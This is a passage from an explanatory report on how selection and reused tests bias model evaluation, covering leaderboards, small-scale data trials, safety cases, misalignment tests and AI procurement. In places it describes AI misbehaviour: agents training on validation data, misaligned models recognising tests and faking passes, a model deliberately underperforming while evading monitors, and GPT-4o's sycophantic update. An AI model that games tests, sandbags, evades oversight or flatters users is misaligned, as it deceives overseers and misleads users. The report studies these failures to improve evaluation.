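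The comparison changed several features at once, including the fixed split, hidden labels, external scoring and separate selection data. Separate selection data made little difference when tested directly, so most of the benefit must come from the other changes. Part of the benefit also comes from finding better models, because the scores guide the search as well as the final choice. This may be why hiding the labels helped so much here but not in Brilliantov and colleagues' best-of-N runs, where independent attempts never used each other's scores. AIRA2's picks still fell about 4 percentile points short of the submissions that proved best in hindsight. The researchers warn that real overfitting may still appear as agents get more computing power.

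### The danger in reusing validation data

Statisticians have long worried about a more general form of this problem. If someone fixes k models in advance and scores them on n examples, the largest error is roughly proportional to √(log k / n), which grows very slowly with k. If they instead use each score to design the next model, the largest error can grow much faster.

Suppose an attacker submits 400 sets of random answers to a leaderboard with 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The best set will score about 55% by luck. The attacker then answers each question by majority vote among the roughly 200 sets that scored above 50%. Each of these sets matches the correct answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages into a score of about 64%. On new questions, the attacker's accuracy would still be 50%.

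Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show that the error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow with √k under such use. Their alternative releases less information:

1. Store the best score released so far.
2. When a new submission arrives, compare its score with the stored one.
3. If the new score is better by more than a fixed margin, round it, release it and store it.
4. Otherwise, release the old score again.

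Participants therefore learn nothing from small differences, which are mostly noise. Blum and Hardt prove that the displayed best score stays within about (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the best true performance so far, however participants use the feedback. The Ladder does not promise an accurate score for every submission, which earlier work had shown to be computationally infeasible for very large numbers of adaptive queries. In their experiments, an attack quickly distorted an ordinary leaderboard but caused only a small bias in the Ladder. On real submissions to a Kaggle competition, where little overfitting had occurred, the two leaderboards produced almost the same ranking.

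Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, found an attack that biases the original Ladder and added random noise to resist it. The noise improves the error bound from about n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4). For n = 10,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound falls from 4.6 percentage points to 2.5, compared with 1.0 when the models don't depend on earlier scores.

Ordinary competitors overfit far less than an attacker could. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined 120 Kaggle competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Kaggle shows competitors their scores on one part of the test set and bases the final ranking on a hidden part. If competitors had overfitted to the visible part, their scores should have dropped on the hidden one.

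Submissions mostly did not overfit the test set, even in competitions with up to 35,000 submissions. In the 34 competitions that used accuracy, the average difference was usually within 2 points and about as likely to be a rise as a fall. Five competitions had larger drops. Three of these had very few test examples, one had data from only seven people, and one had not divided its test set randomly. The top tenth of submissions showed signs of mild overfitting, typically below 1 point. The researchers suggest at least 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

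This is good evidence about scores, but weaker evidence about whether the best entry won. Noise alone can reorder competitors with nearly equal scores, so a competition can reward the wrong entry even without overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues chose not to study changes in rank because of this noise.

### Why reuse often does little harm, and when it does

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested one explanation on AI agents. A model can overfit to a validation set only if information about that set reaches the model. A description of a successful training strategy that is only a few words long cannot contain much information about individual validation examples.

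The experiments used Claude agents on eight datasets, including images, text and census records. One agent searched for good models using validation scores. Another program condensed that agent's strategy into at most 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and a new agent tried to reproduce the model from only that description and the training data. The reproduced model came within 5% of the original's performance, or beat it, at 38 of the 41 points where the search had found an improvement.

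The researchers also tested searching agents that saw only whether each model beat the best so far, not its score. On all eight datasets, these agents did as well as those that saw full scores, or slightly better. The agents seem not to have needed exact scores, because they were mostly choosing between strategies whose effects were large enough to detect without them.

Yes-or-no feedback also makes the risk easy to calculate. If an agent submits T models, the number of possible answer sequences up to its j-th improvement is

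N = (T − 1)! / [(j − 1)! (T − j)!]

The agent's choice can then be treated as a choice from a fixed list of N models. With 50 submissions, the seventh improvement has about 14 million possible histories. But the margin of error depends on √(log N), so with 5,000 validation examples it only about doubles, from 2.4 points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh. A sharper calculation for the five classification datasets gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points, and scores on validation and new data differed by at most 1.9 points.

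Bertran and colleagues also review other explanations. Competing models tend to make the same mistakes, so there are fewer independent chances of a lucky score than there are models. Each score reveals less information on tasks with many possible answers than on yes-or-no tasks, which makes attacks harder. The worst-case theory assumes someone who is trying to exploit the scores, while most developers use familiar methods to look for a better model.

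Small validation sets remove much of this protection. The searches that overtuned most in Schneider and colleagues' experiment had as few as 100 validation examples, while Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 for a competition. Heavy reuse of a set that small can lead to choosing a bad configuration over a good one, even if nobody is trying to exploit the set.

Giving agents direct access to the validation examples is more dangerous. When Bertran and colleagues did this and told the agents to maximise the validation score at all costs, some trained on the validation data. On several tasks, the researchers increased the incentive to do so by using smaller validation sets or deliberately wrong labels. At 38 of 102 points, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on new data.

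New agents given a description of up to 128 tokens could not reproduce these false gains. Flagging every result whose reproduction fell short by more than 5% caught all 38 false gains and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64 results. A team can check an agent's submission the same way by giving a fresh agent only the training data and a short description of the method. This will expose an agent that trained on the answers, but a 5% threshold is far too coarse to tell which of two close candidates is better.

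## Choosing by small-scale trials

The searches described so far train every candidate at full size, which developers of large language models can rarely afford. A team with 25 candidate collections of training text (corpora) and the budget for one large model usually trains a small model on each corpus, then trains the large model on the corpus that gave the best small model. This adds a source of error that a longer test cannot remove, because the best corpus for a small model may not be the best for a large one.

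The team never finds out whether it chose well, because it trains only one large model. Judging the method requires training a model of the target size on every corpus, including those that did worse in the small trials. *DataDecide* notes that earlier work had not done this. Researchers had instead pointed to an impressive large model trained on the winning corpus, or to accurate forecasts of a few large models' scores.

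### An experiment that trained every option

*DataDecide* trained models on 25 corpora at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). Each combination was trained with three random seeds, for a total of 1,050 models and about 820,000 hours on H100 chips. The corpora were well-known web collections and variants that differed in filtering, mixing and removal of duplicates.

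The reference for each corpus was the average accuracy, on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, of three 1-billion-parameter target models trained on it. The simplest selection procedure ranks the corpora by the accuracy of small models of a single size. With 150-million-parameter models, it ordered about 80% of the 300 pairs of corpora correctly. Training one such model takes about 2% of the compute needed for a target model, so all 25 trials took about half the compute of one target run.

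A more elaborate procedure fits a *scaling law*, a curve that predicts a large model's performance from several smaller ones. The main version works in two steps for each corpus:

1. Fit the model's loss L (its error in predicting the correct answers' text) as a function of training compute C: L = A/C^α + E.
2. Fit accuracy as a function of loss: accuracy = a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b.

The team extends both curves to the target size and picks the corpus with the highest predicted accuracy. In principle, this can detect a *crossover*, where one corpus is better for small models and another for large ones, which ranking at a single size cannot do. But none of the eight versions the researchers tried made better decisions than single-size ranking for the same compute. The five most accurate versions mispredicted the target models' accuracy by 2.6 to 3.2 points on average, and errors of that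 size can easily hide the difference between two good corpora.

Changing the score helped more. A small model may get nearly every hard question wrong whatever it was trained on, but it may still give the right answer a higher probability after training on one corpus than on another. On five of the ten benchmarks, ranking small models by these probabilities predicted the large models' accuracy better than ranking them by accuracy did. Decision accuracy rose from little better than chance to about 80% on two sets of programming problems, but stayed near chance on two sets of mathematics problems. For trial models close to the target size, accuracy was again the better guide.

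*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* extends this idea by scoring how well a small model predicts each token of an expert's written solution. Its best measure is how often the expert's next token is among the model's top five guesses, with more weight on common tokens. With 4-million-parameter models, this measure ordered more than 85% of *DataDecide*'s pairs correctly, using about a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute per model. The researchers tried 80 measures on the same 25 corpora, so the winner's curse probably inflates the best one's result.

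### Signal and noise

Some benchmarks were much more useful than others. *DataDecide*'s small models could predict results on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, with 100,000 times less compute than the target. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the only predictions better than chance came from partly trained versions of the target models. *DataDecide* attributes these differences to how widely scores differ between corpora, compared with how much they vary between seeds on the same corpus. MMLU works well because its scores vary little between seeds, and ARC Easy because its scores differ widely between corpora.

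*Signal and Noise* turns this explanation into a measure of a benchmark's usefulness:

- Signal = (highest model's score − lowest model's score) / average score
- Noise = standard deviation of a model's score over its last few saved versions / its average score
- Signal-to-noise ratio = signal / noise

If small models trained on different corpora score between 30% and 40%, and a typical model's score varies by 0.5 points near the end of training, the signal-to-noise ratio is about 20. Across benchmarks, this ratio correlated with decision accuracy (0.79), while signal and noise separately showed little correlation with it. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) found correlations of 0.81 to 0.85 across five economic and strategic games. That study compared short tests with longer tests of the same models, so it supports the ratio as a measure of a test's precision but does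 not show that small models predict large ones.

The ratio is a weaker guide to which corpus is best. Its signal depends only on the best and worst models, so one terrible corpus can give a benchmark a high ratio even if the leading corpora are indistinguishable.

*Signal and Noise* tested three ways to improve decisions. Keeping only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest ratios raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points. Averaging scores over the last few saved versions of both the small and large models raised it from 68.9% to 71.3% on a combined score from 30 benchmarks. The largest gains came from replacing accuracy with *bits per byte*, which measures how poorly a model predicts the text of the correct answer. The figures below are for 150-million-parameter trials and 1-billion-parameter targets:

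| Benchmark | Ratio, usual score | Ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH (mathematics) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |
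| Combined score, 30 benchmarks | 10.0 | 31.5 | 77.0% | 83.7% |

The 90% for mathematics is the accuracy of predicting which large model will have the best bits per byte, because *Signal and Noise* defines decision accuracy using the same score at both sizes. *DataDecide* found that probabilities from small models could not predict which large model would solve the most mathematics problems. They predicted the better model in more than 80% of pairs only when the large models were also scored by probability. The gain is therefore much smaller than the table suggests for a developer who cares about how many problems a model solves.

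### What 80% of pairs means for the pick

Suppose five corpora, A to E, would give a large model accuracies of 60%, 59%, 55%, 54% and 53%. Each of these three small trials orders eight of the ten pairs correctly:

| Order in the small trial | Pick | Pick's true rank | Regret, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, E, C, D | A | 1 | 0 |
| B, A, C, E, D | B | 2 | 1 |
| C, A, B, D, E | C | 3 | 5 |

The normal model from earlier gives rough estimates for 25 corpora. A decision accuracy of 80% (a tau of 0.6) corresponds to a correlation r between small-trial score and true performance of sin(0.6 × π/2), or 0.81. Choosing the corpus with the top small-trial score then captures 81% of the possible gain over a random choice. This pick is the best corpus a little under half the time, and its average true rank is between 2 and 3. If the corpora's true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points,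 expected regret is about 0.75 points. The small trials would then be well worth their compute, though the real corpora include several variants of the same sources and may not follow this model.

*DataDecide* does not report the pick's regret or true rank, but readers can calculate both from the project's released models and results. They would find the top corpus in each of the three 150-million-parameter trials and look up its average accuracy at 1 billion parameters. To avoid inflating regret, they would use two of the target seeds to identify the best corpus and the third to compare it with the pick.

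### Training settings can change the winner

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, do measure regret. They argue that *DataDecide*'s reference is flawed because it used the same training settings for every corpus at a given size, while a real developer would tune the large model to the chosen corpus. They tuned their own target models separately for each of 23 corpora, which brought the project to more than 20,000 training runs.

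The small trials turned out to be very sensitive to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model. One web corpus beat a version of itself with more duplicates removed, but lost to it at a slightly higher learning rate. The researchers explain this with an approximation for a single training step at learning rate η:

change in loss ≈ −aη + bη²/2

Here a measures how well the step's direction suits the validation data, and b measures the harm from overshooting. Suppose corpus X has a = 1 and b = 4, while corpus Y has a = 0.9 and b = 1. At η = 0.01, X lowers the loss more (0.0098 against 0.0090), but at η = 0.1, Y lowers it more (0.085 against 0.080).

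Their remedy is to train the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. The resulting models are poor, but they give a better ranking of the corpora. The rank correlation with a larger, tuned model's results rose from below 0.75 to above 0.92. Under the normal model, this means the share of pairs in the right order rose from under 78% to over 87%.

At the usual learning rate, regret could exceed 0.25 in validation loss when the team took only the top few corpora forward. In the standard units, a loss 0.25 higher means the model gives the correct next token a probability about 22% lower on average. With the low learning rate, regret was much smaller. These figures may overstate regret for ordinary web corpora, because the validation text came from a collection called the Pile and ten of the 23 corpora were altered versions of it.

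*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows that small models are harder to tune in general. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A small trial with only a few settings may therefore favor whichever option happens to suit those settings. When the researchers tried 4 or 16 settings at each size, they could not see a scaling law, and they needed 256 to fit an accurate one. That many runs is practical at small sizes, because one run at 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million.

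Even well-tuned trials can give an unclear answer when extrapolated. Lourie and colleagues compared two places to put the normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside a model in a stable range. "Pre-norm" was better at the sizes they tested, as the field had learned over several years. When they extrapolated to larger sizes, pre-norm stayed ahead if both designs' curves leveled off at the same minimum loss, but "post-norm" eventually overtook it if each curve had its own minimum. Estimates of that minimum varied widely between samples, so the researchers warn against choosing a design only because it has the lowest extrapolated loss.

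They recommend small trials for choosing a model's design but are more cautious about using them to choose data. Models trained on the same data tend to have equal abilities when their loss is equal. This is not always true when the data differ, so the corpus that gives the lowest loss may not give the most capable model.

### Evidence from larger models

*DataDecide*'s 1-billion-parameter target is only about eight times the size of its 150-million-parameter trials, and developers often make bigger jumps. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI, which also produced *DataDecide*, built models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters using experiments of at most 1 billion. The institute chose scores that work at small sizes and removed benchmarks too noisy to guide decisions. This process can produce good models, but their quality does not show whether a rejected option would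 have been better.

In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) tested the method used to choose the proportions of different kinds of text for Olmo 3. They trained small and 1-billion-parameter models on the same mixtures. Small models with at least 15 million parameters ranked the mixtures much as the 1-billion-parameter models did, with a rank correlation above 0.89. Under the normal model, that corresponds to ordering about 86% of pairs the same way. With 1 million parameters, the correlation fell to 0.73. In a test with changing data sources, mixtures chosen through small trials improved on the sources' natural proportions by about 12% at 1 billion parameters. This gain is relative to a default and does not measure regret.

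Two studies include models with more than 1 billion parameters. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) relates scores at 1 billion parameters to performance at up to 32 billion, then applies the relationship to a different dataset. It mainly tests forecasting, since it does not train a large pool of rejected options at 32 billion. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared five training configurations on models with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.80, so only one of the ten pairs was ordered differently at the two sizes. Five configurations are too few to estimate how often the method picks the best one. In the same study, high learning rates that looked promising on the small model could make the large one overfit.

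Rankings can reverse over much smaller jumps when the best choice depends on model size. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) tested how many times to repeat a limited set of training text. At 35 million parameters, 36 repetitions gave a lower loss than 24. At 80 million, 24 gave the lowest loss, 0.139 below that of 36, probably because larger models memorise repeated text more easily. The best count at 35 million was 48, and the nearest count tested at 80 million was 36, so following the small trial would have raised the loss by 0.139. Choosing 16 repetitions, also not the best count, would have raised it by only 0.008.

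A developer can look for such reversals by testing a shortlist at an intermediate size. With *DataDecide*'s models, training on all 25 corpora at 150 million parameters and on the best three at 530 million would take about 1.2 times the compute of one target run, compared with 25 times for training on every corpus at the target size. If the leaders change order between the two sizes, and the change is larger than the variation between seeds, the developer should test them at a third size before choosing.

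## Choosing a model on safety tests

After training a model at full size, a developer has to decide whether it is safe enough to release. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts from a broad claim and divides it into narrower ones that evidence can support. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through one for an AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. The main claim is that the assistant does not raise this risk above a threshold T. Three narrower claims support it:

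1. The assistant can cause this kind of harm only by helping novices along one known pathway.
2. With safeguards in place, that help keeps the risk below T.
3. The safeguards will stay in place and keep working.

To support the second claim, a red team (people paid to get around the safeguards) tries to get answers to harmful requests. The developer estimates the risk from how long this takes, and does not deploy an assistant whose estimated risk is above T.

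That rule turns the test into a selection procedure. Suppose a set of safeguards leaves the risk 20% above T, and the error in the estimate has a standard deviation of 20% of T. These safeguards would pass a single evaluation 16% of the time. If the developer tries five equally weak sets, and the errors are independent, at least one will pass 58% of the time. If a safety case presents only the passing result, readers can't tell whether the developer tried one set or five.

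The most important measure of a safety selection procedure is the probability that it picks an unacceptable model. Regret is a poor measure because picking the best of ten dangerous models gives a regret of zero. The procedure can also reject every model.

### Retrying until a model passes

Alignment researchers disagree about how to use a test for *misalignment*, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Suppose a developer has many ideas for training an aligned model, but only 10% of them work. The test gives the right answer for 90% of aligned models and 90% of misaligned ones. The developer trains a model using a random idea, discards the model if it fails the test, and repeats this until one passes.

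Out of 100 such models, 10 are aligned and 9 of those pass. The other 90 are misaligned, and 9 of those pass too. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned.

The developer could instead train against the test by rewarding the model for passing. If a small change would let a misaligned model pass the test while staying misaligned, training may well produce that change. Nearly every model would then pass, and the chance that a passing model is aligned would stay at about 10%. This is the main argument for using a misalignment test only to accept or reject finished models.

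Only 18 of the 100 models pass, so it takes about 5.6 training runs to get one that passes. If models must also pass a second, equally accurate test with independent errors, the chance that a passing model is aligned rises to 90%, but getting one takes about 11 runs. The method also needs reasonably good ideas and tests. If 1% of ideas work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a passing model has a 2% chance of being aligned.

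These figures assume a new model for each attempt. A pass is much weaker evidence of alignment if the developer retests the same model until it passes. If the developer allows up to five tests and the tests' errors are independent, a misaligned model passes at least once 41% of the time. The chance that a passing model is aligned then falls from 50% to 21%.

Real development usually falls between the two methods. Developers look at test results before deciding what to try next, so some information about the test reaches later models, as with any reused validation set.

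### When training on the test is better

One reply to this argument uses Bayes' rule in terms of odds:

odds of alignment after a pass = [P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)] × odds of alignment before the test

In the example, the bracketed ratio is 9 and the odds before the test are 1 to 9, so the odds after a pass are even. Training on the test usually lowers the ratio, but it may also produce more aligned models. Whether the odds after a pass rise or fall depends on which effect is larger.

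Suppose training on the test raises the pass rate of misaligned models from 10% to 30% and leaves that of aligned models at 90%. The ratio of the aligned pass rate to the misaligned one falls from 9 to 3, so training on the test is safer only if it raises the share of aligned models above 25%. At exactly 25%, a passing model has the same 50% chance of being aligned as before, but each pass takes only 2.2 runs on average. If every model learns to pass, the ratio is 1 and the share of aligned models would have to exceed 50%.

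Such a gain is most plausible early in training, when a model may be too weak to fake good answers. If a model keeps the values it learns early, rewarding good answers at that stage could produce more aligned models, even if the finished model could easily fake the same answers. The case for training on the test depends heavily on whether models do keep these values, which is uncertain.

Some tests are harmful even if nobody trains on them. Suppose a test asks models to report their own mistakes and passes those that report few. An honest model with small flaws would fail, while a deceptive one would pass by reporting nothing. The ratio would be below 1, so the developer would do better to take the first model it trained.

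### Failures as evidence

The calculations so far treat each training idea as an independent attempt. In practice, the ideas come from the same group of researchers and apply to similar models trained on similar data. If one idea fails because alignment is harder than expected, the others will probably fail too.

Suppose alignment is equally likely to be feasible, with 20% of ideas working, or infeasible, with none working. The average share of ideas that work is still 10%. If alignment is feasible, 26% of models pass, made up of 18% that are aligned and 8% that are not. If it is infeasible, 10% pass and all of them are misaligned.

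If the first model passes, it has a 50% chance of being aligned. But a developer who keeps trying will eventually get a pass whether or not alignment is feasible. The passing model has a 69% (18/26) chance of being aligned if alignment is feasible and no chance if it is not, which averages to about 35%.

Each failure makes the bad possibility more likely, so a pass that follows many failures means less:

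| Attempt on which a model first passes | Chance that it is aligned |
|---|---|
| 1st | 50% |
| 2nd | 47% |
| 5th | 38% |
| 10th | 21% |
| 20th | 4% |

A second independent test does not solve this problem if the developer can retry without limit. A model that passes both tests on the first attempt has a 90% chance of being aligned. With unlimited attempts, the chance falls to 48%, because even if none of the developer's ideas work, a misaligned model will eventually pass both tests by luck. If the developer agrees in advance to stop after ten attempts and to release nothing should all ten fail, a model that passes has an 86% chance of being aligned.

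### Taking the top scorer

A developer with several finished models may want to choose the one with the best safety score instead of any that passes. Whether this is wise depends on how a model can get a very high score.

Suppose the scores of aligned and misaligned models follow normal distributions with the same spread, and the pass mark classifies 90% of each correctly. As before, 10% of candidates are aligned, and each one's alignment is independent of the others'. The last column adds a complication, which is that 1% of candidates are misaligned but recognise the test and get a perfect score:

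| Selection rule | Chance that the pick is aligned | Same, if 1% of candidates fake a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| Any model that passes | 50% | 48% |
| Top scorer of 10 | 57% | 52% |
| Top scorer of 100 | 98% | 36% |

If no models are fakers, the top scorer from a larger pool is much safer. But if some are, a pool of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one, and a faker always gets the top score. The heavy-tailed errors discussed earlier pose the same danger. Using a pass mark is less vulnerable, because a perfect score counts for no more than a bare pass.

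The 98% figure would be too optimistic even if no candidates were faking. A developer with 100 candidates probably has variants of only a few models, and variants of the same model are likely to be aligned or misaligned together.

### Models that recognise a test

Clymer and colleagues' safety case includes the narrower claim that the model behaves the same way in the evaluation as it will in deployment. In a February 2026 risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said the biggest challenge for its alignment assessments was the possibility that a model reliably recognises tests and acts differently in them. It judged this risk adequately managed at Opus 4.6's level of capability.

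Later models notice tests more often. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more than earlier models did. It also found that Claude Mythos 5 was significantly aware of tests and did not always say so. Noticing a test does not mean a model is misaligned. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra found that the model could deliberately underperform on evaluations without its monitors detecting it. The researchers had instructed the model to evade the monitors, so the result shows that it can do this but not that it tends to.

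Misaligned models that recognise any test and always pass it would make additional tests much less useful. Suppose a fifth of misaligned models do this in the original example, where 10% of ideas work. A model that passes one test then has a 26% chance of being aligned, instead of 50%. Passing a second test raises this only to 30%, instead of 90%, because the same misaligned models pass both.

A better second test would be hard for models to distinguish from real work. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic based some scenarios on its own staff's use of the model and studied data from real pilot use. It ran most of its important evaluations twice, once normally and once while suppressing internal activity that might lead the model to believe it was being tested. A candidate that behaves well only in the normal run should not count as passing.

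### Rankings that depend on the grader and the attacks

Safety scores also depend on how the answers are graded. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) gave a judge model 12 differently worded sets of instructions and ranked six models under each. The average Kendall's tau between rankings was 0.89, which means about 95% of model pairs stayed in the same order. The safest and least safe models rarely changed rank, but the four in the middle often did.

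A developer choosing the safest of those six would therefore have made the same choice under almost any wording. However, the study graded one fixed answer per prompt, and new answers might have changed the rankings more. By contrast, *Style Over Substance* (2026) found that the ranking on a standard set of attempts to get around models' safeguards was unstable, both when the judge changed and from random sampling alone.

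A model can keep the same safety ranking across tests but pass some and fail others. For requests involving copyrighted text, rewording the judge's instructions changed the share of answers graded harmful by 39.6 percentage points. The choice of attacks can matter even more. In *DARWIN* (2026), four models ranked in nearly the same order across seven attack methods, but the attack success rate against the safest model ranged from 1.7% to 78.5%. A developer that required a rate below 5% would accept this model after the weakest attack and reject it after the strongest.

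Changing the judge's instructions may not make it apply the developer's own standard. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested 13 judge models and found that they broadly kept to their default safety standards, even when told to apply a different policy. It is therefore especially important for people to regrade a sample when the developer has unusual rules or a model scores close to the pass mark.

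The developer should also settle on the judge, its instructions and the attacks before seeing any results. Trying 12 sets of instructions and reporting the most favourable one would be another form of selection, even with only one candidate model.

### The GPT-4o update

A 2025 release shows how good test results can favour the worse candidate. On April 24, OpenAI began updating GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The problem was clear by April 27, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version the next day.

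OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence behind the decision. The new version generally looked good in offline evaluations. It also did well in an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small group of users who were given it with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no deployment evaluation measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described this as "the wrong call".

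A larger A/B test would probably have made OpenAI even more confident in the update, even though users' immediate approval was a poor measure of whether the model served them well. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards, and its A/B tests look at the same kind of rating. The update was therefore trained partly on one of the signals later used to evaluate it, which is close to training on the test.

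The way OpenAI assembled the update may have added to the problem. OpenAI often tests many small changes separately, then combines them into one model. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Good separate results do not guarantee a good combination, so the combined model needed its own test for sycophancy.

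The expert testers' doubts were the only evidence against release. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or unreliable behaviour, even if the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results are good. It also decided to add sycophancy tests to its release process. One case cannot show how often release decisions go wrong, and this one became known because users could see the fault.

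### What a safety case should disclose

To interpret a pass, a reader needs to know how the developer reached it. The safety case should therefore include the number of candidates the developer tried, counting versions abandoned early because of poor safety results. It should also describe each failure and what the developer changed afterward, since a new training idea has very different implications from a small adjustment aimed at the failed test. Finally, it should include at least one result from a reference test.

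In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that it generally tests several snapshots of a model during training, and bases its final judgement of catastrophic risk on the version it plans to release and the trend leading up to it. This is safer than picking the snapshot that scores best, because a lucky result will stand out from its neighbours. But the snapshots share most of their training, so several of them passing a test is much weaker evidence than the same number of independently trained models passing it. The card also identifies which results came from an earlier snapshot without safeguards. Anthropic used that snapshot because refusals would have hidden some of the model's dangerous abilities.

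Anthropic's April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview describes how it tries to keep some tests separate:

1. Audits and monitoring of the model's behaviour serve as the outer test. Anthropic does not train against them or use them to compare possible fixes.
2. When they reveal a problem, the company builds a simple evaluation that reproduces it and uses that evaluation to develop a fix.
3. The training data for the fix comes from a third source, unlike either test.

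The separation is incomplete because findings from the outer test still influence what Anthropic fixes. The company acknowledges this but considers the resulting risk of overfitting low. Mistakes can also break the separation. Anthropic tries not to reward or penalise the model's written reasoning, so that it remains useful as evidence, but in about 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes (rounds of training by reward), a technical error exposed that reasoning to the program that assigned rewards. The company does not know how much this affected the model.

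Keeping a test out of training is not enough if the test is almost the same as one used in training. Researchers have proposed checking for this with models that have known faults. They would train such a model against one detection method, then measure how much less often the fault occurs and how much worse the other methods become at detecting the remaining cases. If the other methods get much worse, they offer little independent evidence.

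Limited real use can serve as a further test, since it sometimes reveals problems that no evaluation covered. Anthropic saw the most concerning behaviour in early versions of Mythos Preview during internal use, not in its evaluations. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reports that a model built for long tasks also failed during limited internal use in ways that existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from those failures and improved the model's alignment and monitoring before restoring limited access. Once a developer has used such failures to improve a model, it needs fresh evidence to judge the result.

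Developers may be unwilling to publish their failed attempts because the details could reveal how they train their models, but they can show these attempts to an outside reviewer instead. Anthropic gave METR (2026), an independent evaluator, the unredacted version of its risk report on Opus 4.6 and answered more than two dozen questions about it. METR also assessed the redactions and tried to mark where its conclusions relied on evidence the public could not see. A reviewer with similar access could confirm how many candidates a developer tried and how many failed.

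## Buying an AI system: judging a procurement evaluation

An organisation that buys an AI system usually draws up a shortlist, tests the bids, weighs quality against price, signs a contract and then uses the product for years. It can lose the best system at any of these stages, and a good test cannot bring back a system that dropped out earlier.

### The shortlist

Many buyers start from public leaderboards, but it is often uncertain which system should rank first, and the tasks tested may differ from the buyer's. Zhao, Bangash and colleagues (2024), in *On the Workflows and Smells of Leaderboard Operations (LBOps)*, collected 721 leaderboards for large AI models and identified eight recurring kinds of flaw in how leaderboards are designed or run.

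The best product may also be missing from the evaluation because its maker declined to take part. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparison, for the English health service, of software that detects diabetic eye disease. Eight of the 25 invited makers took part. If their decisions were unrelated to quality, the best of the 25 products had only a 32% chance of being included.

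Under the normal model from earlier, if the products' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of eight random products is on average 1.1 points less accurate than the best of 25, and the best of four is 1.9 points less accurate. The loss would be smaller if weak vendors were more likely to decline, but a buyer can seldom check that. A buyer who invites every eligible vendor and records who declined can at least see how much of the market the test missed.

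### Testing the bids

In a vendor-run demonstration, the vendor chooses the cases and can rehearse them. Vendors' published figures have a similar weakness. *Independent and openly reported head-to-head comparative validation studies of AI medical devices* (Cleland, Tufail and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2021 American test of seven eye-screening systems. The systems' sensitivity, the share of diseased eyes they detected, ranged from 51.0% to 85.9%, and the results were worse than the vendors' own. Buyers could not use the results to choose a system because the vendors had insisted on anonymity.

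Rudnicka and colleagues avoided both problems. Vendors submitted their software to a secure server, never saw the human grades, and appear by name in the results. None of the images had been used to develop any of the systems.

A buyer's own test may contain too few of the cases that matter. About 0.5% of women at a Swedish breast-screening clinic had a cancer that screening detected, so 300 consecutive examinations would contain one or two cancers. A sample of that size is enough to estimate how often a system raises false alarms, but it has too few cancers to compare how many each system finds. To compare detection, the buyer would have to add examinations with known cancers from its archive.

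Even then, a test on 300 cases can distinguish only systems that differ a lot. Health Imaging, a trade publication, reported a test of three leading lung-cancer algorithms on 300 scans, 100 of them showing cancer. The algorithms scored 0.88, 0.90 and 0.92 on ROC AUC, the ranking measure described earlier. By a standard approximation, each score has a standard error of about 0.02, so the test could not reliably distinguish algorithms whose scores were only 0.02 apart.

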